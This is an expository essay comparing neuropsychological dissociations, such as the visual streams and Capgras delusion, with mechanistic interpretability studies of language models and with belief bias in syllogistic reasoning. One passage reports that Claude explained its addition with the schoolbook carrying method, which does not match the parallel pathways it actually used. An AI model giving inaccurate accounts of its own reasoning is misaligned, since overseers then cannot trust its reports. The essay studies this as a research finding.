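The raw effects differed between grasping and showing the size by hand, but after the correction, Kopiske and colleagues found no reliable difference between grasping and any of the other tasks. The comparison with choosing a circle gave p = 0.94, so the two corrected effects were almost identical.

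Angela Haffenden and Goodale had proposed that the circles affect grip because the brain treats them as obstacles. In the usual figure, the large circles are far enough from the disc for the fingers to fit in the gap, but the small ones aren't. Kopiske and colleagues separated size from distance by adding displays with small circles far away and large circles close by. If the circles acted as obstacles, people should have opened their hands wider for the large, close circles. Instead, they opened their hands half a millimetre wider for the small, distant circles, as the illusion predicts.

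In a further test, the experimenters found two discs for each person that looked equal in size when one was surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. On average, the first disc measured 30.63 millimetres and the second 29.48. If grip followed true size, it should have differed by about 1.06 millimetres between the discs. It differed by about 0.3 millimetres, which was not reliably more than zero. People also judged the physically larger disc to be very slightly larger, by about the same proportion, so this small difference in grip may have come from an imperfect match between the discs.

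For this illusion, then, an observer who knew that a disc looked larger to someone could predict that person's grip about as well as their judgement, without knowing anything about visual streams. But the result doesn't prove that one state controlled both. If one state did, people who showed a larger illusion in their judgements should also have shown a larger one in their grip. The correlations between the two were weak, from −0.04 to 0.30, and only five of nine were reliably above zero. But measurements of grip are noisy, so even a fully shared state would have produced only moderate correlations.

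### What remains of the two streams

Robert Whitwell and Goodale, who defend the theory, objected that a single display is not a fair test because the original experiments used pairs. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues defended their design in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* Whitwell, Garach and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as well as their hands in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (2023). They again found that the illusion had little effect on grip, and argue that this was not because people look at the target and ignore the circles around it.

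Another defence is that the Ebbinghaus illusion may arise before the two streams divide. *Effects of cortical distance on the Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions* reviews evidence that it depends on V1, which feeds both streams. The illusion is weaker, though still present, when the disc and the circles are shown to different eyes. *Network dynamics underlying alterations in apparent object size* concludes that higher visual areas may contribute too. To the extent that the illusion arises in V1, Milner and Goodale's theory predicts an effect on grip. The replication then doesn't count against the theory, but the 1995 experiment is also poor evidence for it.

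Other illusions may offer better tests. The inside of a hollow face mask looks like an ordinary face that sticks out. In 2006, Grzegorz Króliczak and colleagues asked people to mark the position of a small magnet on such a mask, or to flick the magnet off. People marked the magnet at its illusory distance but reached to its true distance when flicking it, even though goggles blocked their view as soon as the hand moved.

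In *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, Henke (2024) argues that results of this kind strongly support two separate *representations*, one for perception and one for guiding action. Henke thinks they only moderately support two separate *systems*, because a single system could produce both representations. The philosopher Thor Grünbaum doubts even the first conclusion, because people might use one representation for both tasks but convert it into behaviour in different ways. For instance, they might use the positions of an object's edges to set their grip and its overall size to make a judgement. Henke replies that Grünbaum would need a different conversion for each combination of illusion and task, while two representations explain them all. That makes Grünbaum's view less attractive but doesn't rule it out for any particular experiment.

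At the start of 2026, the anatomical streams are well established, but their independence is in doubt. *A fresh look at the two visual streams* argues that they no longer appear to be isolated systems. Patients such as D.F. provide stronger evidence for a perception-action division than the Ebbinghaus illusion does.

### Size and relative size

Someone who thinks content predicts behaviour can reply that the two streams represent different things. The dorsal stream might represent an object's size, and the ventral stream its size relative to its surroundings. "The system represents this object's size" would then be too vague a description, and a more exact one would predict the behaviour without mentioning routes.

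Some of the evidence fits a division by content better than one between perception and action. *Effects of cortical damage on binocular depth perception* describes tests of D.F.'s use of binocular disparity. *Absolute* disparity concerns one object and depends on where the eyes are pointing, while *relative* disparity compares two objects. D.F. used absolute disparity as well as other people did, but relative disparity did not help her. She could use absolute disparity to judge whether an object was near or far, so her difficulty depended on the kind of information and not only on whether she was acting or reporting. In *A visual illusion that influences perception and action through the dorsal pathway*, de la Malla, Brenner and colleagues found that a person with extensive damage to both ventral streams could still judge how fast an object was moving.

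The reply explains the findings on size itself much less well. D.F. cannot accurately show the width of a single block with her fingers, though the task doesn't require her to compare the block with anything. If she had lost only the perception of relative size, she should succeed. In the replication, the surrounding circles affected grip as much as judgement, so grip was not tracking size independently of context.

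A more specific content, such as "how far to open the hand to take hold of this now", would fit D.F. better. It explains why she succeeds when she reaches for an object at once but fails when she reaches after a delay or to one side of it. But, as with the frog's cells, researchers could choose this content only after they found out what the state guides. In D.F.'s case, they did this by testing delayed and displaced reaches.

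### Faces that people recognise without knowing it

People with acquired *prosopagnosia* lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury, though they may still know people by their voices. In 1984, the neuropsychologist Russell Bauer tested a patient, L.F., with a method borrowed from lie detection. He showed L.F. familiar faces, read out five names for each and measured his skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. L.F. couldn't name the faces, and he did no better than chance at picking the right name from the five. Yet his largest skin response came with the correct name for about 60 per cent of the faces, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

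Other patients show signs of *covert recognition* when they learn names. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images* reports that some learn to pair a face with a name faster when the name is correct, even though they don't recognise the face.

Bauer suggested that the brain processes faces along two routes. A ventral route identifies the person and retrieves knowledge about them, and a dorsal route produces an emotional response. On this account, L.F.'s injury damaged the ventral route and spared the dorsal one.

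According to *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification*, Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close, was a kind of "inverse prosopagnosia". If the ventral route works but the emotional one doesn't, a man will see that the woman in front of him looks exactly like his wife but won't have his usual emotional response to her.

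Ellis and Young's model predicted that Capgras patients would lack the larger skin response that most people have to familiar faces. In 1997, they and their colleagues tested five Capgras patients, five psychiatric patients on similar medication and five members of the public. The Capgras patients' skin responses were about the same for familiar and unfamiliar faces. Their responses to sounds were normal, so they had not lost skin responses in general. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* points out that the prediction came before the finding. The groups were small, but the result is impressive because a claim about routes led researchers to something nobody had observed in these patients.

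An observer who relied on the label "this is a familiar face" would have predicted the wrong behaviour in both conditions. Some state in L.F.'s brain fits the label, so the observer would expect him to say that he knows the face. Some state in the Capgras patient also fits it, since he can say whom the face resembles, so the observer would expect him to greet his wife as usual. In each case the observer needs to know which route carries the state and whether it reaches speech, emotion or both.

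The route by which information enters the system also matters. In 1997, William Hirstein and Vilayanur Ramachandran described a man who called his parents impostors when he saw them but accepted them when they spoke to him on the telephone. He still knew who his parents were and could still respond to them, but seeing them did not trigger that response the way hearing them apparently did.

Some cases fit the model less well. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* describes a patient with Lewy body dementia who was also poor at recognising famous faces and voices, so the ordinary recognition route is not always intact. The paper also mentions that the emotional response may fail because of a broken connection between the ventral visual areas and emotional areas, which would make a separate dorsal route unnecessary. *Capgras delusion for animals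 and inanimate objects in Parkinson’s Disease* reports a delusion that extended beyond people, which a fault confined to faces can't explain.

### Why a missing response may not be enough

A man who feels nothing on seeing his wife could conclude that he was ill, or that he no longer loved her. Ellis and Young thought that patients choose the impostor explanation through "some sort of rationalisation strategy". *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* reviews two-factor theories, which hold that such an experience is only part of the cause, and that a second fault is needed to explain why the patient keeps the belief when family and doctors tell him it is false. Max Coltheart and others locate this fault in the ability to evaluate beliefs, and link it to damage in the right frontal lobe.

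The main evidence comes from people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Unconscious knowledge* cites a 1995 study in which Daniel Tranel and colleagues found the opposite pattern to prosopagnosia in such patients. The patients recognised familiar faces but showed no larger skin response to them than to unfamiliar ones, and they were not deluded.

| Group | Can say whose face it is, or whom it resembles | Larger skin response to familiar faces | Says the person is an impostor |
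|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some people with prosopagnosia | No | Yes | No |
| People with frontal damage in the 1995 study | Yes | No | No |
| Capgras patients in the 1997 study | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in the delusion. If the patients had the same fault in their response to faces, something else must explain the difference. But the faults may not be the same, because skin response is a crude measure. People with this kind of frontal damage often respond weakly to all sorts of emotional pictures, so a wife's face may seem less strange to them than to someone whose other responses are normal. A second fault is still the more natural explanation of why a patient keeps the belief for months, but the skin-conductance results alone don't prove there is one.

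Prediction-error theories offer another account, in which the brain expects a response to a familiar face and the delusion is a reaction to the mismatch when none comes. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* argues that the two approaches are compatible, because an error signal could prompt the strange idea and poor evaluation could let it persist.

### Identity and familiarity

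As with size, one could say the routes carry different contents. The ventral route would represent who the person is, and the emotional route only that the person is familiar. People with Capgras delusion would then represent a person's identity but not their familiarity, and the reverse would hold in prosopagnosia. This describes the broad pattern well and is a better label than "this is a familiar face".

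Bauer's result is hard to fit into this scheme. L.F. looked at the same face while he heard all five names, so the familiarity of the face could not have made his response larger for one name than for another. If the other names were familiar too, the response must have depended on whose face it was. The faster learning of correct names also requires information about identity. So the route that produces covert recognition seems to carry more than a signal that the face is familiar, unless weak signals from the damaged ventral route produced these results.

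The second possibility is plausible. In 1993, Martha Farah, Randall O'Reilly and Shaun Vecera trained a network to associate faces with names and then removed some of its units. The damaged network could no longer name most of the faces, but it relearned correct pairs faster than it learned incorrect ones, so damage to a single route was enough to produce this form of covert recognition. In 2000, Ellis and colleagues described a Capgras patient who recognised faces automatically in behavioural tests but had no larger skin response to familiar ones. Behavioural signs of covert recognition can therefore occur without the skin response, and the relearning effect may be poor evidence of what the emotional route represents.

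Even if "identity" and "familiarity" are the right labels, they do not predict the delusion. The Capgras patient denies that the woman is his wife, so the state that lets him recognise her features does not determine who he believes she is. The patients with frontal damage also seem to identify faces without the usual response, but they accept their relatives as genuine. To predict which patient will claim to see an impostor, we would need to know how the missing response affects his beliefs and whether he can still reject an explanation that others find absurd.

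## How language models add, and what happens when a route is removed

Neuropsychologists have to learn about separate routes from injuries that happen to damage one of them, whereas researchers studying a language model can switch off or alter any part and run the same input again. Finding out how one model adds two small numbers still took a lot of work.

### 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. It found two main pathways that run in parallel. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92, which gives the answer's rough size. In the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5, which gives the last digit. A companion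 paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also distinguishes a third pathway, of intermediate precision, which helps to fix the size of the sum.

The two main pathways give the answer only in combination. The estimate is 92, and the closest number to it that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so this method is exact whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 from the true sum. An estimate of 89, which is 6 too low, would have led to 85.

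Each pathway raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and these increases add together, so the model doesn't need to calculate these distances. In the invented example below, the size pathway gives ten points to 92 and one point less for each step away from it, down to zero. The last-digit pathway gives eight points to any number that ends in 5.

| Answer | Points for size | Points for last digit | Total |
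|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 95 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 105 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Without the last-digit pathway, 92 would win. Without the size pathway, every number that ends in 5 would tie.

Experiments on the real model broadly fit this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 with high confidence. The size pathway still kept the answer in the nineties, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, however, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the inputs did not affect the last-digit pathway.

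Architecture also explains why the model has a feature for "6 and 9" at all, when it might have gone straight from the digits to "ends in 5". A feature of this kind adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair of numbers that sums to 5. Let p(a) be the contribution of the first number and q(b) that of the second, with any threshold already subtracted. Then

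[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step, and the features for particular pairs of digits provide it. Someone who knew only that the model could add would have no reason to expect these features.

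The same "6 and 9" feature is also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A feature's effect also depends on the context. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9", but they also supply the 9 that later features multiply by 3 to get 27, which the model outputs.

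### How the researchers drew the graph

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and its features together approximate the outputs of the model's MLPs. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

For each prompt, they built a substitute model in which these features replaced the MLPs. They copied the attention patterns from the real model and added a correction wherever the features failed to reproduce an MLP's output. In the substitute, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

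effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t.

An *attribution graph* shows the active features as points and these effects as lines. The researchers removed the least influential points, which typically reduced the number of points tenfold and the amount of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. They then grouped similar features by hand and tested the result by changing those groups in the real model.

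The graph doesn't show what determines where the model attends. For example, after "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, Claude completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an attention head attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to such graphs. The graphs still don't explain the corrections, and they omit features that matter because something has kept them inactive. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

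The substitute may also reach the right output in a different way from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. This is a serious worry for a study that reports parallel pathways. The best evidence that the pathways are separate in the real model is that suppressing its last-digit features left the size pathway mostly intact. The separation is therefore fairly secure, but the number of steps in each pathway is less certain.

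### What Claude said it had done

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this version of the question contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Claude resembles Stich's speakers, who use a rule of grammar but can't state it. Unlike them, it does give a rule, but a different one from the rule it uses, because its training text contains many descriptions of how people add.

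Both methods give the answer 95, and they can also produce some of the same mistakes. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model whose estimate of the sum was a little too low. An observer who believed Claude's explanation would predict its correct answers but would be wrong about the effects of interventions, such as the answer 98.

### Twelve months and a base-10 adder

Earlier research had found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents the months as points around a circle, with December next to January. Small transformers trained on clock-style arithmetic also calculate with circles, so it was natural to expect Llama to answer "What month is six months after August?" by going halfway round the circle.

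*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model works out which month is six months after August by adding ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

The model combines the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Patching in a different starting month just before this MLP could produce the answer for that month. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the model had already combined the inputs. Probes detected the circle of months at the month's own token, but they could not reliably detect a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

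Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. Moving the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". In the other direction, a patch from "six months after August" into a sum led the model to output 14 or, sometimes, 114. Across the months prompts, such patches gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and they never produced a month. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve, yet patches from those prompts gave different numbers.

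Llama adds numbers by representing them on circles whose periods suit base-10 arithmetic. On a circle of period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T have the same position.

| Period | Some numbers at the same point as 14 | Angle between 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 16, 18 | 180° |
| 5 | 4, 9, 19 | 72° |
| 10 | 4, 24, 34 | 36° |
| 20 | 34, 54, 74 | 18° |
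| 50 | 64, 114 | 7.2° |
| 100 | 114, 214 | 3.6° |

The large circles separate numbers that are far apart, and the small ones separate neighbours. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 coincide on every circle, which fits the stray answers of 114. Claude's last-digit pathway does roughly what the period-10 circle does, but some of Claude's features, such as those for sums that begin with particular digits, don't fit the circle description.

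Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero left it at 86 per cent. Each group of neurons handles one period. Removing just the two neurons for period 2, which distinguish odd from even, shifted the model's predictions towards the numbers next to the right answer.

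The label "circle of months" was therefore accurate but led to the wrong prediction, because the neurons that combine the month with the interval use the month's number rather than its place on the circle. A better description of the content, "the total is 14", correctly predicts the patches' effects, but choosing it over the first description required finding out what layer 18 computes.

Even the better description doesn't always predict the answer. Llama often goes wrong on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?", where the correct total is 30. In 63 per cent of patches from questions it had answered incorrectly, the correct total was present. An observer who found the 30 would expect "June", but the later layers had failed to convert the total into the right month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how that conversion works, and they examined only one model and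 only addition questions.

### Heads that step in

Removing the 28 neurons did great damage, but removing other important components often does surprisingly little. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others turn attention away from it. Three *name mover* heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

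When the researchers removed the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the name. These *backup* heads are hard to find by removing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked heads by their apparent importance in the intact model. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head with a probability of 0.60, not much better than chance. When the paper instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed, the probability was 0.94.

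Part of the backup effect may occur without any spare heads taking over. GPT-2 also has heads that lower the score of the name that the name movers copy. Suppose the name movers add 6 to Mary's lead over John, these opposing heads subtract half of whatever the name movers add, and everything else adds 1. The lead is then 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. Removing the name movers also removes the opposing heads' effect, so the lead drops to 1, a fall of 3 instead of 6.

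*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like self-repair is of this kind. It finds that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model. On the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that follow its proposed rule are counterweights. Both processes may be at work in other models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text were removed, one after another, from the model Pythia-410M. The backup heads then contributed more, while heads that suppress copying lost nearly all their effect.

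The two explanations lead to different predictions about further damage. If a backup head has taken over, removing it too should impair the behaviour. If the loss was small because a component that had opposed the removed one became less active, there may be no backup head to remove.

### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether each task has one main circuit, an idea that backup heads don't rule out. They repeatedly searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the same task with names, each time penalising connections that an earlier search had chosen. They found 20 good circuits. Two of them had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about as many as chance would produce. Each got every sentence right when the researchers set all other connections to zero. One circuit had just three connections, and a search that excluded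 any one of them still found a good circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, not only after damage. Their experiments show that each circuit is sufficient for the task. It is harder to say whether the intact model relies on all of them, because a network with more than 95 per cent of its connections set to zero is in a very unusual state. Another result shows how much a circuit's performance depends on the rest of the network. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance for a choice between two names. Yet the remaining network included more than nine-tenths of the second circuit, which had worked perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared connections are important in that setting, or other parts of the network interfere with the second circuit.

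However, different circuits can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task like the A B C A B example in the first section. Some circuits came from prompts made of common tokens and others from prompts made of rare ones. The circuits looked specialised, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The method can detect some differences, since it found one in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules, but it could have missed specialisation inside a single component.

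Conversely, one circuit can account for two different tasks. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. The resulting circuit explained behaviour on both tasks well, although a circuit found with addition alone was useless for the box questions. They also compared circuits from 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each circuit worked well on the other variant in only 43 pairs.

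This makes it hard to explain the behaviour by naming the one connection that made the difference. If any of 20 sets of connections can produce the behaviour, a short description of the task, "give the name that occurs only once", may be a more reliable guide to GPT-2's usual answers than any of the 20 wiring diagrams. Predicting what the model will do after part of it is removed requires knowing the connections.

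### Is a route idle if nothing happens without it?

The experiments with backups suggest that a component may be in use even if removing it changes nothing. He and Wu tested this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (November 2026), using small language models built for the purpose. In these models, one module tracks who holds each object and another tracks where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the modules have to exchange information through a shared channel called the workspace. For two of the models, He and Wu added a second channel and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples, so that the models learned to answer without it.

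Their main test replaces a message in the workspace with one from another story. In the first story, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen with the football. The researchers put the second story's message about the football into the first story and ask where the football is. If the message has no effect, the model should still answer "room". If the message contains a finished answer that the receiving module passes on, the model should answer "kitchen". If the message only identifies Bill as the one with the football, and the receiving module looks Bill up in its own memory, the model should answer "hospital".

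| Result, out of 512 questions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost with the workspace set to zero | 22 | 6 |
| Answers of the "hospital" type after a transplanted message | 76 | 134 |
| The same after random noise of matching size | 3 | 2 |

The second row shows that both models use the workspace, and that its message had more influence in the second model. The first row alone would suggest that the workspace hardly matters, and matters least in the second model, because the other channel can still supply the right information when the workspace sends nothing. A transplanted message conflicts with the information from the other channel, so the outcome depends on which has the stronger effect.

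These models could work unusually well without the workspace because they had also been trained without it. They clearly show what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary models. He and Wu also trained models whose workspace really was almost idle. Setting it to zero left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and transplanted messages changed none of them. Ablation alone would not have distinguished this case from the other two models.

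A large effect from removing a route can leave unclear what the route was used for. Two further models had the same design and differed only in their training data, and both failed without the workspace. Transplants showed that training had led them to use it differently. In one, the receiving module passed on a finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while in the other it combined the message with its own memory every time.

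### Do several mechanisms add up to understanding?

If a model's answers come from many partly redundant mechanisms, it is unclear what it would mean for the model to understand something. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a language model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table, which corresponds to the residual stream, and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. The jury delivers one verdict, although no single juror has grasped the whole case.

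Queloz and Beckmann start with a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether to trust it. The model's past success doesn't help her much with an unusual case, so she needs to know whether a sound process produced this answer. They think this amounts to asking what the model understands. The ordinary concept of understanding assumes that several abilities have a single source. We expect someone who can explain a thing to be able to apply it, and we doubt the understanding of someone who can't explain it. These expectations are unreliable for language models, because Claude adds correctly but explains its method wrongly.

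They propose that a model understands something when it has sound circuitry for it, the right inputs reliably activate that circuitry, and the circuitry controls the output. Several mechanisms can meet these conditions together. In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), they distinguished understanding of concepts, facts and general principles, and stressed that the mechanisms behind all three coexist with cruder shortcuts.

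In the addition case, the model's later features represent a single complete answer, 95. A sceptic who says that the model has no single content to report is therefore right only about the earlier stage, when one pathway represents "near 92" and another "ends in 5". The combined method is exact as long as the estimate is close enough, and this soundness belongs to the two pathways together, as Queloz and Beckmann's account allows. Claude's mistaken explanation doesn't support the sceptic either. There was something true to report, a rough estimate and a last digit, but apparently that information didn't reach the part of the model that produces explanations.

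Llama's failures with months also fit the account well. The adder works correctly and is active at the right time, but it doesn't control the answer when the conversion fails. Saying which condition Llama fails is more informative than saying only that it does or doesn't understand the question.

The sceptic has a better case in He and Wu's transplant experiments. There, one channel carries the information that Jeff has the football, and the other that Bill does. Until one channel prevails, it is hard to see what could make it true that the model believes either. The same may apply to a model in which the validity of an argument competes with the plausibility of its conclusion. Queloz and Beckmann can say that the channel controlling the output is the one that counts, but an observer can't identify that channel from the two contents alone and has to intervene or wait for the answer.

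Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that human brains also do many things at once, but reply that in people the relevant abilities go together reliably enough for us to speak of one understanding. That seems right for most people. But D.F. could post a card through a slot even though she couldn't match the slot's angle, which shows that keeping these abilities together depends on connections that an injury can break.

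## Validity and plausibility in syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, which depends only on the argument's form. Its conclusion is *plausible* if it fits what people know about the world. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

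| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore, robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore, mice are insects. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form, but the one about roses is easier to accept because its conclusion is true.

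Someone judging validity should ignore plausibility, but people and language models often fail to. Psychologists call this a *content effect*. "Content" here means an argument's subject matter as opposed to its form, not what an internal state is about. The effect makes it possible to test a label such as "this argument is valid", because an argument's validity and plausibility don't always match.

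### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found in three experiments that logic and belief both strongly affected people's judgments. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives the acceptance rates. When the conclusion was believable, 92 per cent of participants accepted it, whether or not the argument was valid. When it was unbelievable, 46 per cent accepted it if the argument was valid and 8 per cent if it was not.

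The mistake is easy to make with the kind of argument they used. Navarro and Foxcroft give this example: all addictive things are expensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but the premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive.

Evans and colleagues also recorded what participants said as they worked. Some seemed to justify a decision they had already made, while others reasoned from the premises to the conclusion. Belief had only a small effect on the people who started from the premises, and logic had some effect even on those who concentrated on the conclusion.

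Dual-process theories explain belief bias by distinguishing a fast, intuitive process (System 1), which favours believable conclusions, from a slow, deliberate one (System 2), which can check whether those conclusions follow from the premises. In keeping with this, *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found that people were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

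Supporters disagree about how the processes interact. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss a "selective scrutiny" account, in which people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. This would explain why validity made no difference to whether people accepted believable conclusions in the 1983 study. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses the time people spend inspecting the problems to argue that the two processes run in parallel.

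Other psychologists doubt that there are two processes. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* treats beliefs as matters of degree and reports that, for most of the arguments it tested, people's inferences were coherent more often than expected by chance, regardless of how believable the premises were. It concludes that a single process could explain the bias. Another concern is statistical. Changes in percentages are hard to compare when they start from different levels, so the larger effect of belief on invalid arguments may be partly an artefact of the measure. Poddar and colleagues trace this concern to work by Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit.

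### Ten models and 1,280 syllogisms

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside language models for the source of the bias. They tested ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 1,280 syllogisms. These covered all 64 combinations of premises in traditional logic, filled in with sets of related words such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half the conclusions were true and half were false. The models answered "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

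The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, next to that of the people in 1983.

| Argument | People, 1983 | Qwen, immediate answer | Qwen, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 92% | 100% | 98.67% |
| Valid, implausible | 46% | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid, plausible | 8% | 67.50% | 86.64% |
| Invalid, implausible | 92% | 98.04% | 100% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect by how much accuracy improves when plausibility favours the right answer, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. For Qwen's immediate answers this is

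½ × [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ × (0.3908 + 0.3054) ≈ 0.348.

A value of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means it fully determines the answers. With written reasoning, the effect fell to 0.096. The same formula gives 0.65 for humans, though they judged different arguments.

Belief affected people's judgements more on invalid arguments, whereas plausibility had a larger effect on valid arguments in nine of the ten models and about the same effect on both in the tenth, Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-32B's answers also depended on form when the conclusion was plausible, as it labelled all the valid arguments valid but only about a third of the invalid ones. Selective scrutiny therefore fits the human results better than it fits this model's.

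Written reasoning lowered the content effect in nearly all of these models, but it doesn't always help. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick's content effect rose from 3.83 to 10.11 percentage points, on a related measure, when the worked examples it was given included step-by-step reasoning. Very small effects may also be due to chance. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) calculate that an unbiased model with 98 per cent accuracy would show an effect of about 2.3 points by chance on a test with roughly 48 arguments of each kind.

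Qwen's immediate answers look as if validity and plausibility each add to a single score. For invalid arguments, a plausible conclusion raised the odds of the answer "valid" from about 0.02 to 0.48, or 24-fold. The odds for valid, implausible arguments were 1.56. If plausibility also multiplied these odds by 24, the model would call 97 per cent of valid, plausible arguments valid, close to the actual 100 per cent. But the answers alone can't show how the model produces such a score.

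### Two directions that overlap

To find out, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last token, just before it answered. At each layer they calculated

validity direction = average activation before "valid" − average activation before "invalid".

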